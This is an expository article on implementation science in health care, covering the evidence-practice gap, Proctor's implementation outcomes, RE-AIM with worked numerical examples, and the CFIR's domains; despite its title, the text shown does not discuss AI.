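# Implementation science: frameworks for getting proven practices adopted, and their use for AI safety methods

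## What implementation science studies and how wide the evidence-practice gap is

Implementation science studies how practices that research has shown to work come into everyday use, and why they often do so late or only in part. Most of this research concerns health care. The evidence-practice gap is the difference between what research supports and what practitioners do. The history of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, shows how wide the gap can be. By 1971 four trials had shown that the drug cut deaths from heart attack by 25%. It became routine care only 17 years later, according to *Actioning the findings of hard endpoint clinical trials as they emerge* (2024), a review of how kidney medicine takes up new evidence. In the meantime researchers ran 29 more trials and assigned 20,000 people to a placebo. Balas and Boren (2000), in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health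 Care Improvement*, report that experts took 13 years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs after trials had indicated that they worked. Citing a 1989 source, they give the drugs' rate of use as 20%.

The field got its name from the journal *Implementation Science*. *Welcome to Implementation Science* (Eccles and Mittman, 2006), the editorial that launched the journal, defined implementation research as the scientific study of ways to promote the "systematic uptake of research findings" and other evidence-based practices in everyday care, in order to improve health services. The definition includes the study of what influences professionals and organisations. Eccles and Mittman argued for a new journal because papers on the subject were scattered across clinical, public health and health services journals, which mostly printed final results and left out the preparatory work and context that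 another team would need to repeat a success. Balas and Boren trace concern about slow adoption back to 1843, when Oliver Wendell Holmes urged doctors in Boston to wash their hands before examining pregnant women, advice that took decades to become universal practice.

Telling people about a practice is different from getting it used. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks* (Nilsen, 2015) uses "diffusion" for unplanned spread, "dissemination" for planned efforts to bring a practice to its audience, and "implementation" for putting the practice to use within a setting. A hospital that emails a new guideline to its doctors has disseminated it but not yet implemented it.

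The field also depends on distinguishing the intervention, which is the practice people are to adopt, from the implementation strategy, which is whatever someone does to get it adopted. Influenza vaccination is an intervention. A reminder to the clinician that a patient is due for the vaccine is an implementation strategy, and it does good only if more patients get vaccinated. Balas and Boren cite a pooled analysis of 33 studies, covering 1,547 clinicians, in which such prompts raised the delivery of preventive care by 13.1% overall, with effects from 5.8% for cervical smears to 18.3% for influenza vaccination. These figures measure how well the prompts work, not how well the vaccine works. The literature uses the two terms less consistently. Balas and Boren, for example, call reminders "information interventions", and readers often have to work out from the context which of the two a paper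 has tested.

### The claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice

Papers on implementation very often begin with the statement that research takes 17 years to reach practice, usually citing Balas and Boren (2000). Policy-makers picked the idea up quickly. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a National Academies report on the American health system, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years".

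Balas and Boren give the 17 years in one sentence, as an average drawn from earlier studies, but their own calculation comes to 15.6 years. They took nine procedures, including influenza vaccination, mammography and beta-blockers after a heart attack, and divided each procedure's latest known rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. On average, use had risen by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure starting from zero would reach half of the eligible patients in 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years. Other studies had found that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews, papers and textbooks, which leaves 9.3 years for the move from textbooks into use.

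This rough calculation assumes that nobody used the procedure when the trial came out and that use then grew at a constant rate. The average also covers very different cases. The years that Balas and Boren cite imply that use rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year for clot-dissolving drugs and about 5.9 for cholesterol screening. At those rates, the drugs would take 45 years to reach half of patients, and the screening would take eight and a half. If they had averaged the nine waiting times instead of the nine rates, the answer would have been about 20 years. The 50% threshold is also a choice, and Balas and Boren ask whether it is high enough to count as success.

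Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at how other researchers use the paper. They found 135 English-language articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite it. Of these, 77 cite it for the 17 years and 28 more for the general point that implementation takes too long. Thomson and colleagues want the habit to stop, for four reasons:

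- The paper does not support a blanket figure, because the lag varied with the medical specialty and with what each study counted as reaching practice. The spread among the nine procedures bears them out.
- The evidence is 25 years old. It predates social media, smartphones and most of the field's own frameworks. That is a good reason to distrust the number today, though it does not show that the lag has shrunk.
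- Nobody has established how fast implementation ought to be. A low-risk practice with strong evidence can move quickly, but winning trust takes time, and a deliberate delay can leave room to adapt a practice to its setting. During the COVID-19 pandemic some clinicians rushed to use ivermectin, which was unproven.
- The number suggests a straight road from finding to use, when the actual process is contested and political.

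Even a perfect measurement of a delay would not show how much of it was waste. Most of the delay in adopting streptokinase was plainly waste, but waiting some years may be right for a treatment backed by one small trial.

Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, repeated the estimate for five cancer control practices and, where they could, tracked recorded use over time instead of assuming it grew in a straight line. The practices took an average of 15 years to go from landmark study to 50% use, ranging from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. A straight line fits the mammography record poorly. Sixteen years after the 1971 trial, 30.2% of women aged 50 to 74 had had a recent mammogram. Five years later the share had passed half, and in 1998 it levelled off. The timing of guidelines also varied. Doctors' advice to quit smoking passed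 50% use four years before the first guideline recommended it, whereas colorectal screening had a guideline within three years of its trial but took another 12 years to reach half of adults.

All five practices had passed 50% by the time Khan and colleagues wrote, so their average leaves out any practice that stalled below 50%. They also had to drop cancer treatments because the guidelines changed too fast to follow. A national average can also hide long delays for some patients. Colorectal screening reached half of non-Hispanic white adults in 2005 and half of Black adults in 2008, but didn't reach half of Hispanic adults until 2018.

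Research now seems to reach reference works much sooner than 6.3 years after publication. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined citations in UpToDate, an online reference that more than a million clinicians use. Of the articles that UpToDate eventually cited, half appeared there within a year of publication. Three-quarters of the cited phase III trials (the large late-stage tests of a treatment) appeared there in the same year they were published. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (2025) reports an average of 1.7 years from a phase III publication to a recommendation in German cancer guidelines updated between 2022 and 2024. These figures exclude the many studies that never reached the reference works. In nine of the 18 specialties, UpToDate cited fewer than one in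 ten phase III trials. A citation also doesn't mean that a doctor has changed a prescription, and the estimate of 9.3 years from textbook to patient has no comparable update.

*Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates ranging from a median of eight years between publication and guideline to a mean of 28 years between the enabling science and a drug on the market. These estimates measure different intervals, and Alper and colleagues write that nobody knows whether any of them still holds. Their own study, so far only a protocol, will trace 159 trial reports on anaemia drugs in kidney disease into guidelines. The evidence so far supports the claim that several useful practices took well over a decade to reach half of the people they were meant for, but not that a constant delay applies to research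 in general.

### How much recommended care patients receive

Another way to measure the gap is by the share of guideline-recommended care that patients receive at a given time. The best-known estimate comes from *The quality of health care delivered to adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch, Adams and colleagues, 2003). The researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas, asked about their health care and, with written consent, copied their medical records for the previous two years. They checked the records against 439 indicators of good care, covering 30 conditions as well as prevention. Participants had received 54.9% of recommended care (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 55.5).

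The shortfall was widespread. RAND's *The First National Report Card on Quality of Health Care in America*, a summary of the same project, reports that no community was consistently best or worst and that every sociodemographic group was at risk of poor care. Quality varied far more between conditions. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) account of the results, patients received 68% of recommended care for coronary artery disease, 45% for diabetes, 39% for pneumonia and 11% for alcohol dependence.

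A count of this kind depends on the recommendations behind it, which can become outdated. The AAFP's list of failings includes the fact that only 45% of heart attack patients received beta-blockers. *Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in Older People* (2024) notes that two decades later, the REDUCE-AMI trial found no significant benefit from these drugs in patients who had early coronary artery imaging and whose hearts still pumped normally. Part of what looked like a gap in 2003 might not count as one today, and clinicians ought to give up some widely used practices.

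*The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (2024) compared residents' records from 2021 with evidence-based indicators, using 26,731 assessments. Care matched the indicators 53.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.6 to 57.7). The rate was highest for bladder and bowel care, at 81.3%, and lowest for depression, at 12.2%, although the depression estimate is very uncertain (1.6 to 36.8). Rates at individual facilities ranged from 34.1% to 66.4%. The overall rate is close to the 54.9% found about twenty years earlier, and both studies found similarly wide variation between conditions. The comparison doesn't show whether care has changed, because the studies differ in country, patients and indicators, and a review of records can miss care that staff gave but did not write down.

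### Theories, models and frameworks by purpose

Early attempts to close the gap had little theory behind them. Nilsen cites a review of guideline studies in which only 10% gave an explicit rationale for their strategy, and a remark by Eccles and colleagues that such research resembled "an expensive version of trial-and-error". Researchers have since produced so many theories, models and frameworks that choosing among them has become difficult.

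In Nilsen's usage, a theory explains how and why certain factors lead to a result, so it can be used to make predictions. A model is a simplified description, and in this field it usually sets out the steps from research to practice. A framework sorts factors into categories without explaining how they affect the result. Authors use these labels inconsistently, so Nilsen classifies all three by whether people use them to guide implementation, understand what influences its results, or evaluate it.

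| Purpose | Kind | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the process | Process model: the steps to take | Knowledge-to-Action Framework |
| Explain what influences the result | Determinant framework: a structured list of barriers and facilitators | Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR); Theoretical Domains Framework; PARIHS (Promoting Action on Research Implementation in Health Services) |
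| Explain what influences the result | Implementation theory: how particular factors produce change | COM-B (capability, opportunity, motivation, behaviour); Organizational Readiness; Normalization Process Theory |
| Explain what influences the result | Classic theory: borrowed from another discipline | Rogers's Theory of Diffusion |
| Evaluate implementation | Evaluation framework: what to measure | RE-AIM (reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation, maintenance); the implementation outcomes of Proctor and colleagues |

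The boundaries between types of framework are loose. The Theoretical Domains Framework condenses 33 theories of behaviour change, but it counts as a determinant framework because it drops the causal mechanisms in those theories. Researchers have also used it, along with COM-B and Normalization Process Theory, for evaluation. THIS Institute, a research institute in Cambridge, recommends RE-AIM for guiding the implementation process as well as evaluating it in *Explain THIS*, its guide for health service staff.

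Sorting the tools by kind is useful mainly because each kind leaves out something that another supplies. In a hospital where few staff get vaccinated against influenza, managers using a process model would look for barriers before choosing a strategy, but the model would not list the barriers. A determinant framework lists them, from the cost of the vaccine to the attitude of senior doctors, but gives little help with what to do next. Nilsen adds that studies tend to assess such factors one at a time, although two minor barriers can together make a serious one, and that the barriers people name in a survey may not be the ones that stop them. Combining tools fills some of these gaps but risks mixing conflicting assumptions, since one theory may attribute behaviour to a person's own beliefs and another to the culture of the organisation. Nilsen says empirical research still has to establish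 whether any of this works better than common sense.

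## Measuring adoption separately from effectiveness

A clinic may introduce a treatment that did well in trials and then find that its patients barely improve. Either the treatment does not work in that clinic (intervention failure) or the staff never delivered it properly (implementation failure). In the first case the managers should look for another treatment, but in the second they should keep the current one and change how they introduce it.

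Data on patients' health cannot show on their own whether a treatment had a small effect or reached few patients. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients with depression, 30% of whom would recover within six months without any new treatment. One clinic introduces a talking therapy that raises the chance of recovery to 50%, but its therapists give the full course to only 250 patients. The other posts a self-help booklet to all 1,000, which raises the chance to 35%. If the first clinic's other 750 patients recover at the usual rate, about 350 patients would recover at each clinic.

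| | Talking therapy | Self-help booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive it | 250 | 1,000 |
| Recoveries expected without it | 300 | 300 |
| Extra recoveries | 250 × 0.20 = 50 | 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 |
| Total recoveries | 350 | 350 |

An evaluator who counted only recoveries would see two equally disappointing programmes and might advise both clinics to give up. Dividing the extra recoveries by the number of patients treated shows that the therapy added 20 recoveries per 100 patients and the booklet added 5. If the therapists could treat everyone, the therapy would add 200 recoveries instead of 50, whereas the clinic that posted the booklet has already gained all it can from it.

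This division gives the right answer only if the 250 treated patients resembled the other 750. If the therapists picked people who were likely to recover anyway, the result would overstate the therapy's effect. Patients who attended only half the sessions would also make it unclear how many to count as treated. A record of delivery narrows down the possible explanations, but measuring the treatment's effect still requires a fair comparison group.

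Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, use the older term "Type III error" for the mistake of declaring an intervention ineffective when the problem was poor implementation. Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, report that a hospital programme to help smokers quit was highly effective when a trained counsellor delivered it and ineffective when respiratory therapists did. Anyone who had seen only the later result might have made this mistake and concluded that the programme itself did not work. The quit rates alone do not explain the difference. The therapists may have skipped parts of the programme, or they may have followed every step without the skill that made it work. Someone would have had to record what the therapists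 delivered to find out.

### The eight implementation outcomes

In 2011 a group led by Enola Proctor proposed eight implementation outcomes for measuring uptake and delivery, separate from service outcomes, such as safety and timeliness, and client outcomes, such as symptoms. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions and reviews how researchers have used them. The table applies the eight outcomes to the talking therapy.

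| Outcome | Meaning | A way to measure it | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether the people involved find the intervention agreeable or satisfactory | Questionnaire for therapists and patients | Early for adoption, later for continued use |
| Appropriateness | Whether they think it fits the setting, its users or the problem | Interviews before the clinic commits itself | Before adoption |
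| Feasibility | Whether the setting can carry it out | Number of times therapists need help or run out of time | During first use |
| Adoption | The intention, decision or first action to use it | Share of therapists who have tried it | Early to middle |
| Fidelity | How closely delivery follows the designers' intentions | Recordings of sessions, scored against the manual | Early to middle |
| Implementation cost | What the effort to introduce it costs | Staff hours and fees for training and supervision | At every stage |
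| Penetration | How far it has spread through the setting | Patients treated, divided by patients eligible | Middle to late |
| Sustainability | Whether the setting keeps it as part of normal operations | Audit of case records after the initial support has ended | Late |

Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are easy to confuse. A therapist may consider the therapy right for depressed patients (appropriate) but dislike its rigid script (not acceptable), and the clinic may have too few rooms to offer it (not feasible). All three depend heavily on what people think. Proctor and colleagues cite a later proposal by Lyon and Bruns to call them perceptual outcomes, and to call adoption, fidelity and penetration behavioural outcomes. The therapy can rate highly on all three perceptual outcomes without anyone using it.

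Later authors often use "sustainment" for what the 2011 list calls "sustainability", and keep "sustainability" for the prospect of continued use. Cost is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the intervention, the implementation strategy and the place. Training one therapist in a small practice can cost much less than retraining a hospital department in the same therapy.

The definitions give researchers a lot of latitude in what to measure. *Implementation Strategies for Web-Based Apps for Screening* (2020), a review of apps that patients fill in for their doctors, lists what several teams counted. One team measured feasibility by how often staff needed help with the app, and fidelity by whether patients got a text message with the link before their appointment. Both measures are concrete and easy to repeat. The same team also interviewed staff and held focus groups, and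 the review classes this single exercise as evidence on six of the eight outcomes.

The last column of the table shows when the 2011 group expected each outcome to matter. Researchers have largely followed that timing. Proctor and colleagues found that studies of early phases tended to measure appropriateness, feasibility, acceptability and adoption, while studies of the sustainment phase most often measured sustainability. But they found little research testing whether an organisation does better if it achieves the outcomes in a particular order.

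### Which outcomes researchers measure, and how well

For their 2023 review, Proctor and colleagues collected 400 empirical studies that cited the 2011 paper and measured at least one of its outcomes. The shares were very uneven:

| Outcome | Share of the 400 studies |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | 52.1% |
| Fidelity | 39.3% |
| Feasibility | 38.6% |
| Adoption | 26.5% |
| Appropriateness | 21.8% |
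| Penetration | 16.0% |
| Sustainability | 15.8% |
| Implementation cost | 7.8% |

Researchers thus know much more about whether people like an intervention than about how many people get it, what it costs to introduce and whether it lasts. A manager deciding whether to pay for a programme would probably want to know the last three.

Two-thirds of the 400 studies were observational. Only 56 examined how an implementation strategy related to an implementation outcome, the kind of research that could show how to improve uptake. The whole scheme depends on the plausible idea that good delivery leads to good outcomes, but only 22 studies looked at whether better implementation went with better clinical results. Proctor and colleagues conclude that the field still does not know how to achieve implementation outcomes. Their sample excludes studies that cite only RE-AIM or another framework, so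 they may have missed some of the progress.

Reviews of particular fields report similar gaps. *Implementation of electronic prospective surveillance models in cancer care* (2023), which covers systems for tracking patients' symptoms, found that studies measured a median of three outcomes. Of these studies, 72% measured feasibility, 9% cost, 4% adoption and 2% sustainability. *Strategies to improve implementation of cascade testing in hereditary cancer syndromes* (2024) examined 27 studies of efforts to test the relatives of people with an inherited cancer risk. On average, the studies measured 2.9 of the eight outcomes, and none measured all eight. Sixteen reported penetration, a far larger share than in the general review, perhaps because a patient's relatives are easy to list and count. Penetration ranged from 10% to 100% in these studies, so evaluations that omit it leave out something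 that varies widely.

In *Implementation of Evidence-Based Psychological Treatments to Address Depressive Disorders* (2025), feasibility was again the most frequently assessed outcome (26 studies), followed by acceptability (19) and fidelity (17). Only eight studies assessed adoption, and only five assessed appropriateness. Many more studies reported fidelity here than in cascade testing, where only one did.

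Even when researchers measure an outcome, they often use weak questionnaires. In *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings*, Khadjesari, Boufkhed and colleagues (2020) found 55 instruments, some with several scales. Thirty-three dealt with acceptability, seven with appropriateness, four each with adoption, feasibility and penetration, and three with sustainability. None dealt mainly with cost. The reviewers left out fidelity because its measures usually apply to only one intervention.

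Khadjesari and colleagues first rated how well researchers had tested each scale. They rated the testing of reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) as excellent for six of the 62 scales rated, and the testing of validity (whether a scale measures what it should) as excellent for seven of 63. Only two studies had tested whether a scale detects change over time, and both tested it poorly. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire before and after a training course to see whether the course helped.

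These ratings are severe because the checklist takes the lowest mark on any item as the overall mark, so one flaw in a study can give it a low score. On a separate checklist of statistical quality, 12 of the 65 scales scored at least 7 points out of 22, but the reviewers' own team had devised that checklist and had not finished testing it. A scale can also rate poorly on one checklist and relatively well on the other. Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*, presented short questionnaires on acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility. Khadjesari and colleagues rated the testing of the four-item acceptability questionnaire as poor for both reliability and validity, but gave the questionnaire 8 points for statistical quality, the second-highest score among the acceptability scales.

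A later review, *What validated instruments, that measure implementation outcomes, are suitable for use* (2024), looked for instruments suited to paediatric intensive care units. It started with 93 candidates from two earlier reviews, of which 21 met its criteria for quality and practicality. The reviewers added four others, read the underlying papers, and kept only nine, including the three by Weiner and colleagues.

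Poor reporting makes the results even harder to compare. *Six practical recommendations for improved implementation outcomes reporting* (2022) recommends that researchers define each outcome and keep to the definition, state how they will relate it to other measures, and name what they are measuring. It also recommends reporting who supplied the data and at what level. In the therapy example, "acceptability was 80%" could refer to the therapy or the training course, as judged by patients, therapists or managers.

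### RE-AIM and the effect on a whole population

The RE-AIM framework dates from 1999 and starts from the population an intervention is meant to help. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019), a 20-year review, defines its five dimensions. Reach is the number and share of the intended people who take part. Effectiveness is the intervention's impact on the outcomes that matter, including harms. Adoption is the number and share of settings, and of staff within them, willing to start the intervention. Implementation covers fidelity, adaptations, time and cost. Maintenance is whether the results and the programme last.

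Reach and effectiveness concern individuals, while adoption and implementation mainly concern settings and their staff. Maintenance applies to both. It means that a patient's benefit lasts at least six months after treatment, a cut-off that Glasgow and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, or that the programme has become routine in a setting. In one American project on depression care, 10 of 11 clinics carried on after the funding ended, which shows maintenance by the clinics but not whether their patients stayed well.

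Multiplying the dimensions shows how a strong intervention can have little effect on a population. The table compares two imaginary programmes for 100,000 smokers who attend clinics of equal size. An intensive course helps 30% of its participants quit, and brief advice helps 10%. Each row shows how many of the 100,000 remain after that step.

| Step | Intensive course | Brief advice |
|---|---|---|
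| Clinics adopt the programme | 40%: 40,000 | 80%: 80,000 |
| Staff in those clinics take part | 50%: 20,000 | 80%: 64,000 |
| Staff deliver it as intended | 60%: 12,000 | 90%: 57,600 |
| Smokers agree to take part | 40%: 4,800 | 70%: 40,320 |
| Participants quit because of it | 30%: 1,440 | 10%: 4,032 |
| Quitters are still not smoking a year later | 50%: 720 | 50%: 2,016 |

The intensive course gives a lasting benefit to fewer than one smoker in a hundred, although none of its rates looks disastrous. The brief advice is a third as effective per participant but helps nearly three times as many people. Persuading 80% of clinics to adopt the intensive course would double its total benefit, and so would doubling its effectiveness. A trial that measured only quitting among participants would not show this.

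The calculation assumes that every rate applies equally to everyone and that smokers gain nothing from faulty delivery. But the clinics that volunteer may have better staff or richer patients, so RE-AIM also includes representativeness, meaning how closely the participants resemble the people or settings the programme is for. Glasgow and colleagues describe a workplace health programme in which employees with higher incomes, more education and better health literacy were more likely to take part, which the participation rate alone would not have shown.

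### A telephone programme against an intensive one

In their 2006 paper, Glasgow and colleagues tried to build representativeness into summary scores. Their example is an imaginary state health department that must choose between a telephone programme for smokers and an intensive group course with medication. The telephone programme attracts many people but has a modest effect, while the group course attracts few people but has a larger effect.

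The score for individuals multiplies adjusted reach by adjusted effectiveness. The adjustments use effect sizes, which measure differences on a standard scale, often by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. Adjusted reach is the participation rate minus the effect size of the differences between people who joined and people who declined. Adjusted effectiveness is the effect on the main outcomes minus any harm and minus the difference in effect between groups such as men and women.

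| | Telephone programme | Intensive course |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Minus differences between joiners and decliners | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Adjusted reach** | **0.75** | **0.13** |
| Effect on quitting and quality of life | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Minus negative effects | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Minus differences in effect between groups | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| **Adjusted effectiveness** | **0.04** | **0.60** |
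| **Individual index** | **0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03** | **0.13 × 0.60 = 0.078** |

The intensive course scores 2.6 times as high as the telephone programme on this index, but the setting index favours the telephone programme. The setting index multiplies the share of settings that adopt a programme, the share of staff who take part and the share of the programme's components that they deliver, with similar deductions for unrepresentative settings and staff and for uneven delivery. Glasgow and colleagues assume values of 0.22 for the telephone programme and 0.04 for the intensive course, rather than deriving them. For scale, three rates of 60% multiply to about 0.22, and three rates of 34% to about 0.04.

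Taking statewide adoption and likely costs into account, Glasgow and colleagues expect the department to choose the telephone programme. They give no rule for weighing the two indices against each other. Multiplying them would give 0.0066 for the telephone programme and 0.0031 for the intensive course. The telephone programme would have the higher product whenever its setting index was more than 2.6 times the intensive course's.

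The individual index is much less certain than its decimal places make it look. Before deductions, reach times effect is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the telephone programme and 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625 for the intensive course, so the two are nearly tied. The intensive course's lead comes from the deductions, mainly the 0.15 taken off the telephone programme's score because it works better for women and for better-off smokers. If the formula left out differences between groups, the telephone programme would lead 0.1425 to 0.083.

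The meaning of the deductions is also unclear. A participation rate of 0.80 means that 80 in every 100 people took part, but an effect size of 0.05 is not a number of people, so subtracting it from the participation rate gives a figure with no clear meaning. The effectiveness figure can also be negative when nobody was harmed. If the difference between groups had been 0.25, the telephone programme would have scored 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.06, although it helped smokers on average. Because the ideal difference is zero, a programme that worked best for poor smokers would lose as many points as one that worked best for rich smokers. A health department may well want to favour equal benefits, but it could judge that better from separate results for each group.

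Glasgow and colleagues call their indices speculative and acknowledge that nobody can prove multiplication is better than addition or a weighted average. Adding the two adjusted figures gives 0.79 for the telephone programme and 0.73 for the intensive course, which reverses the ranking again. But there is a good reason to multiply unadjusted rates. A course that nobody attends benefits nobody, and multiplication gives it a score of zero, whereas addition would still give it a positive score for the effect it might have had. The product of simple rates is also easy to interpret, for example as the share of all smokers who quit because of the programme.

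The 2006 paper offers further indices for other decisions. To compare programmes for different problems, a planner would multiply the individual index by how common each problem is. Dividing a programme's extra cost by its extra impact measures its efficiency. To compare after-school clubs with churches as places for children's exercise, a planner would multiply the setting index by the number of such places and the average number of children each serves. Glasgow and colleagues also suggest charting each dimension on a scale from 0 to 100, because a single score can hide important differences. Such a chart would help the department choose between the two smoking programmes more than the index would, because it would show the trade-off between a wide reach and a strong effect.

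A summary figure can still reflect what people care about, as an evaluation in the 20-year review shows. A weight-loss programme in Colorado reached more than 30,000 residents. Its evaluators combined cost, number of participants and the share who lost at least 5% of their weight into a cost per successful participant. This cost was lower for African American participants because more of them stayed in the programme and succeeded.

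### What RE-AIM evaluations leave out

By 2019, researchers had applied RE-AIM in more than 450 publications. Glasgow and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, the broadest of which cover work from 2000 to 2012 or 2015. These reviews agree that studies reported adoption and maintenance far less often than the other dimensions. Studies also seldom reported whether the participating individuals or organisations were representative. In an evaluation of third-grade nutrition lessons in one American state, for instance, 39% of public-school classes in that grade took part, but the evaluators did not report how the participating schools differed from the rest. These are the gaps that matter most for predicting what happens when a programme expands, since the next schools to join may be less enthusiastic or have less money.

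The reviews also found that authors confuse reach with adoption. Suppose a health service invites 200 clinics, each with 200 eligible patients, and 50 clinics agree. Adoption is 25%. If 6,000 of the 10,000 eligible patients in those 50 clinics take part, reach is 60% within them but only 15% across all 200 clinics (6,000 of 40,000). An author who reports "60% reach" without naming the denominator leaves readers to believe that overall reach is four times as high as it is. One team in the review of screening apps reported the two measures separately, as the share of practices that agreed to take part and the share of eligible patients approached who completed the assessment. The second figure still leaves out eligible patients whom staff never approached.

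Glasgow and colleagues no longer expect every study to cover all five dimensions. They advise evaluators to choose the ones that matter to the people involved before the study begins. This makes the framework practical for small projects, but it could also entrench the existing gaps in data on adoption and maintenance. Measuring adoption requires data from settings that refused the programme, and measuring maintenance requires data from years after the grant has run out. Choosing in advance stops evaluators from dropping a dimension because the result was poor, but they can still leave one out because it is hard to measure.

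### Attempts to reconcile the two frameworks

Most of the implementation outcomes in common use come from the 2011 list and RE-AIM, according to *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research* (2025). The two overlap but define adoption differently. In RE-AIM, adoption measures how many settings and staff are willing to start an intervention and how representative they are, whereas in the 2011 list the intention to try an intervention is enough to count as adoption. RE-AIM also has no separate categories for acceptability, appropriateness or feasibility.

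The CFIR Outcomes Addendum, by Damschroder and colleagues, maps both onto the CFIR, the determinant framework that lists barriers and facilitators. It keeps adoption, implementation and sustainment as its three implementation outcomes. Each can also be assessed in advance, as the likelihood that people will decide to use the intervention, deliver it or keep delivering it. The addendum reclassifies acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as "antecedent assessments", which may help to predict the outcomes but are not outcomes themselves. Proctor and colleagues count acceptability as an outcome, and found it measured in over half of their 400 studies.

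This reclassification makes sense for the problem at the start of the section. Therapists' approval of a therapy is no evidence that they delivered it, so it cannot help an evaluator tell implementation failure from intervention failure. It may still help explain a failure once someone has found it.

The Addendum splits penetration into two measures. It counts the share of trained staff who deliver an intervention as an implementation outcome, and the share of eligible patients who use it, like RE-AIM's reach, as an outcome of the intervention itself. If therapists never offered the talking therapy to the 750 patients who did not get it, delivery failed, but if the patients turned it down, the therapy may be at fault. A single penetration rate mixes the two cases, so an evaluator would need to record offers as well as treatments.

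The Addendum is a proposal in a debate article, and it responds to limited demand for change. Of the 376 articles on the CFIR reviewed for it, 16 made recommendations related to adding outcomes, as did 13 of the 157 authors who answered a survey. How to classify cost remains unresolved. Depending on the definition, cost may be a cause or a result, and may belong to the implementation or to the intervention.

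Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, went further and reworked the whole vocabulary. From 53 publications they extracted 55 labels for implementation outcomes and sorted them into three "modes", or conditions of the process:

- *Engagement* covers readiness, acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility and the decision to adopt.
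- *Active implementation* covers use, fidelity and cost.
- *Integration* covers the ways in which an intervention becomes routine and lasts.

Five "attributes" describe how thorough the process is in any of these modes. Depth is how fully an intervention penetrates an organisation, and breadth is how widely it spreads to other organisations and people. The others are pace, adaptation and de-implementation (the removal of old practices). For example, a practice could be followed with high fidelity on one hospital ward (active implementation) but be little used elsewhere in the building (low depth) and not spread to other hospitals (low breadth).

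The scheme covers matters missing from the 2011 list, such as speed and the removal of what an intervention replaces. It also shows that sources use terms inconsistently. One uses "scale-up" for spread within a single organisation, while another uses the closely related "scaling-up" for expansion to more people. Of 16 publications on lasting use, 14 apply "sustainability" to actual continued delivery and two reserve it for the prospect of continuing.

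The new vocabulary seems unlikely to reduce the confusion. Balayah and colleagues place penetration under depth and reach under breadth, but Proctor and colleagues calculate penetration as the number of people who receive an intervention divided by the number eligible, which is how reach is usually calculated. The Addendum treats the two as equivalent when both refer to patients. Balayah and colleagues also prefer "modes" to "stages" because implementation does not run in a straight line, yet they describe active implementation as the natural next step after engagement.

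Researchers have yet to test the framework, and they have few or no instruments for measuring depth, breadth or de-implementation. Balayah and colleagues excluded work on private for-profit organisations because they expected implementation outcomes to be very different there.

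## Finding the barriers in an organisation with the CFIR

When staff do not deliver an intervention as planned, researchers can use the CFIR to find out why. It is one of the most widely used checklists of possible barriers and facilitators, and researchers use it to decide what to ask, sort the answers and compare organisations. The CFIR draws on earlier theories and was published in 2009 and revised in 2022.

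Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* after receiving hundreds of requests for help and seeing the framework misused in grant applications and papers. They say the CFIR should not be used to design an intervention, to set out the steps for introducing one, or to explain why it helped some recipients and not others. They recommend a development framework for design and a process model for the steps. The CFIR does not explain recipients' results because it describes organisations. It could help explain why therapists offered a talking therapy to only a quarter of their depressed patients, but whether a treated patient recovers depends on other factors, such as the patient's motivation, which researchers should take from the theory behind the therapy.

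The ban on design is less strict than it sounds. In *Application of the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) in Implementation Research*, Reardon and Domlyn (2026) list developing interventions among the framework's uses. They mean that designers can look for likely barriers while they can still change the design.

### The five domains

The 2022 version of the CFIR sorts 48 factors, called constructs, and 19 subconstructs into five domains (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022, *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*).

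| Domain | Constructs (subconstructs) | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 8 (0) | The intervention itself | *Relative advantage*: it is better than current practice or the alternatives. *Complexity*: it has a wide scope or many connected steps. |
| Outer setting | 7 (3) | The environment around the organisation, such as a hospital system or a state | *Policies and laws*: legislation, guidelines or accreditation standards support it. *Market pressure*: competition with similar organisations, or imitation of them, drives it. |
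| Inner setting | 11 (10) | The organisation that introduces the intervention | *Compatibility*: it fits existing workflows and systems. *Relative priority*: it matters compared with other initiatives. *Tension for change*: the present situation is intolerable. |
| Individuals | 13 (0) | People's roles and characteristics | *Implementation leads*: the people who lead the effort. *Opportunity*: a person has the time, scope and power to fulfil a role. |
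| Implementation process | 9 (6) | The activities used to introduce the intervention | *Engaging*: attracting people to take part. *Planning*: setting roles, steps and goals in advance. |

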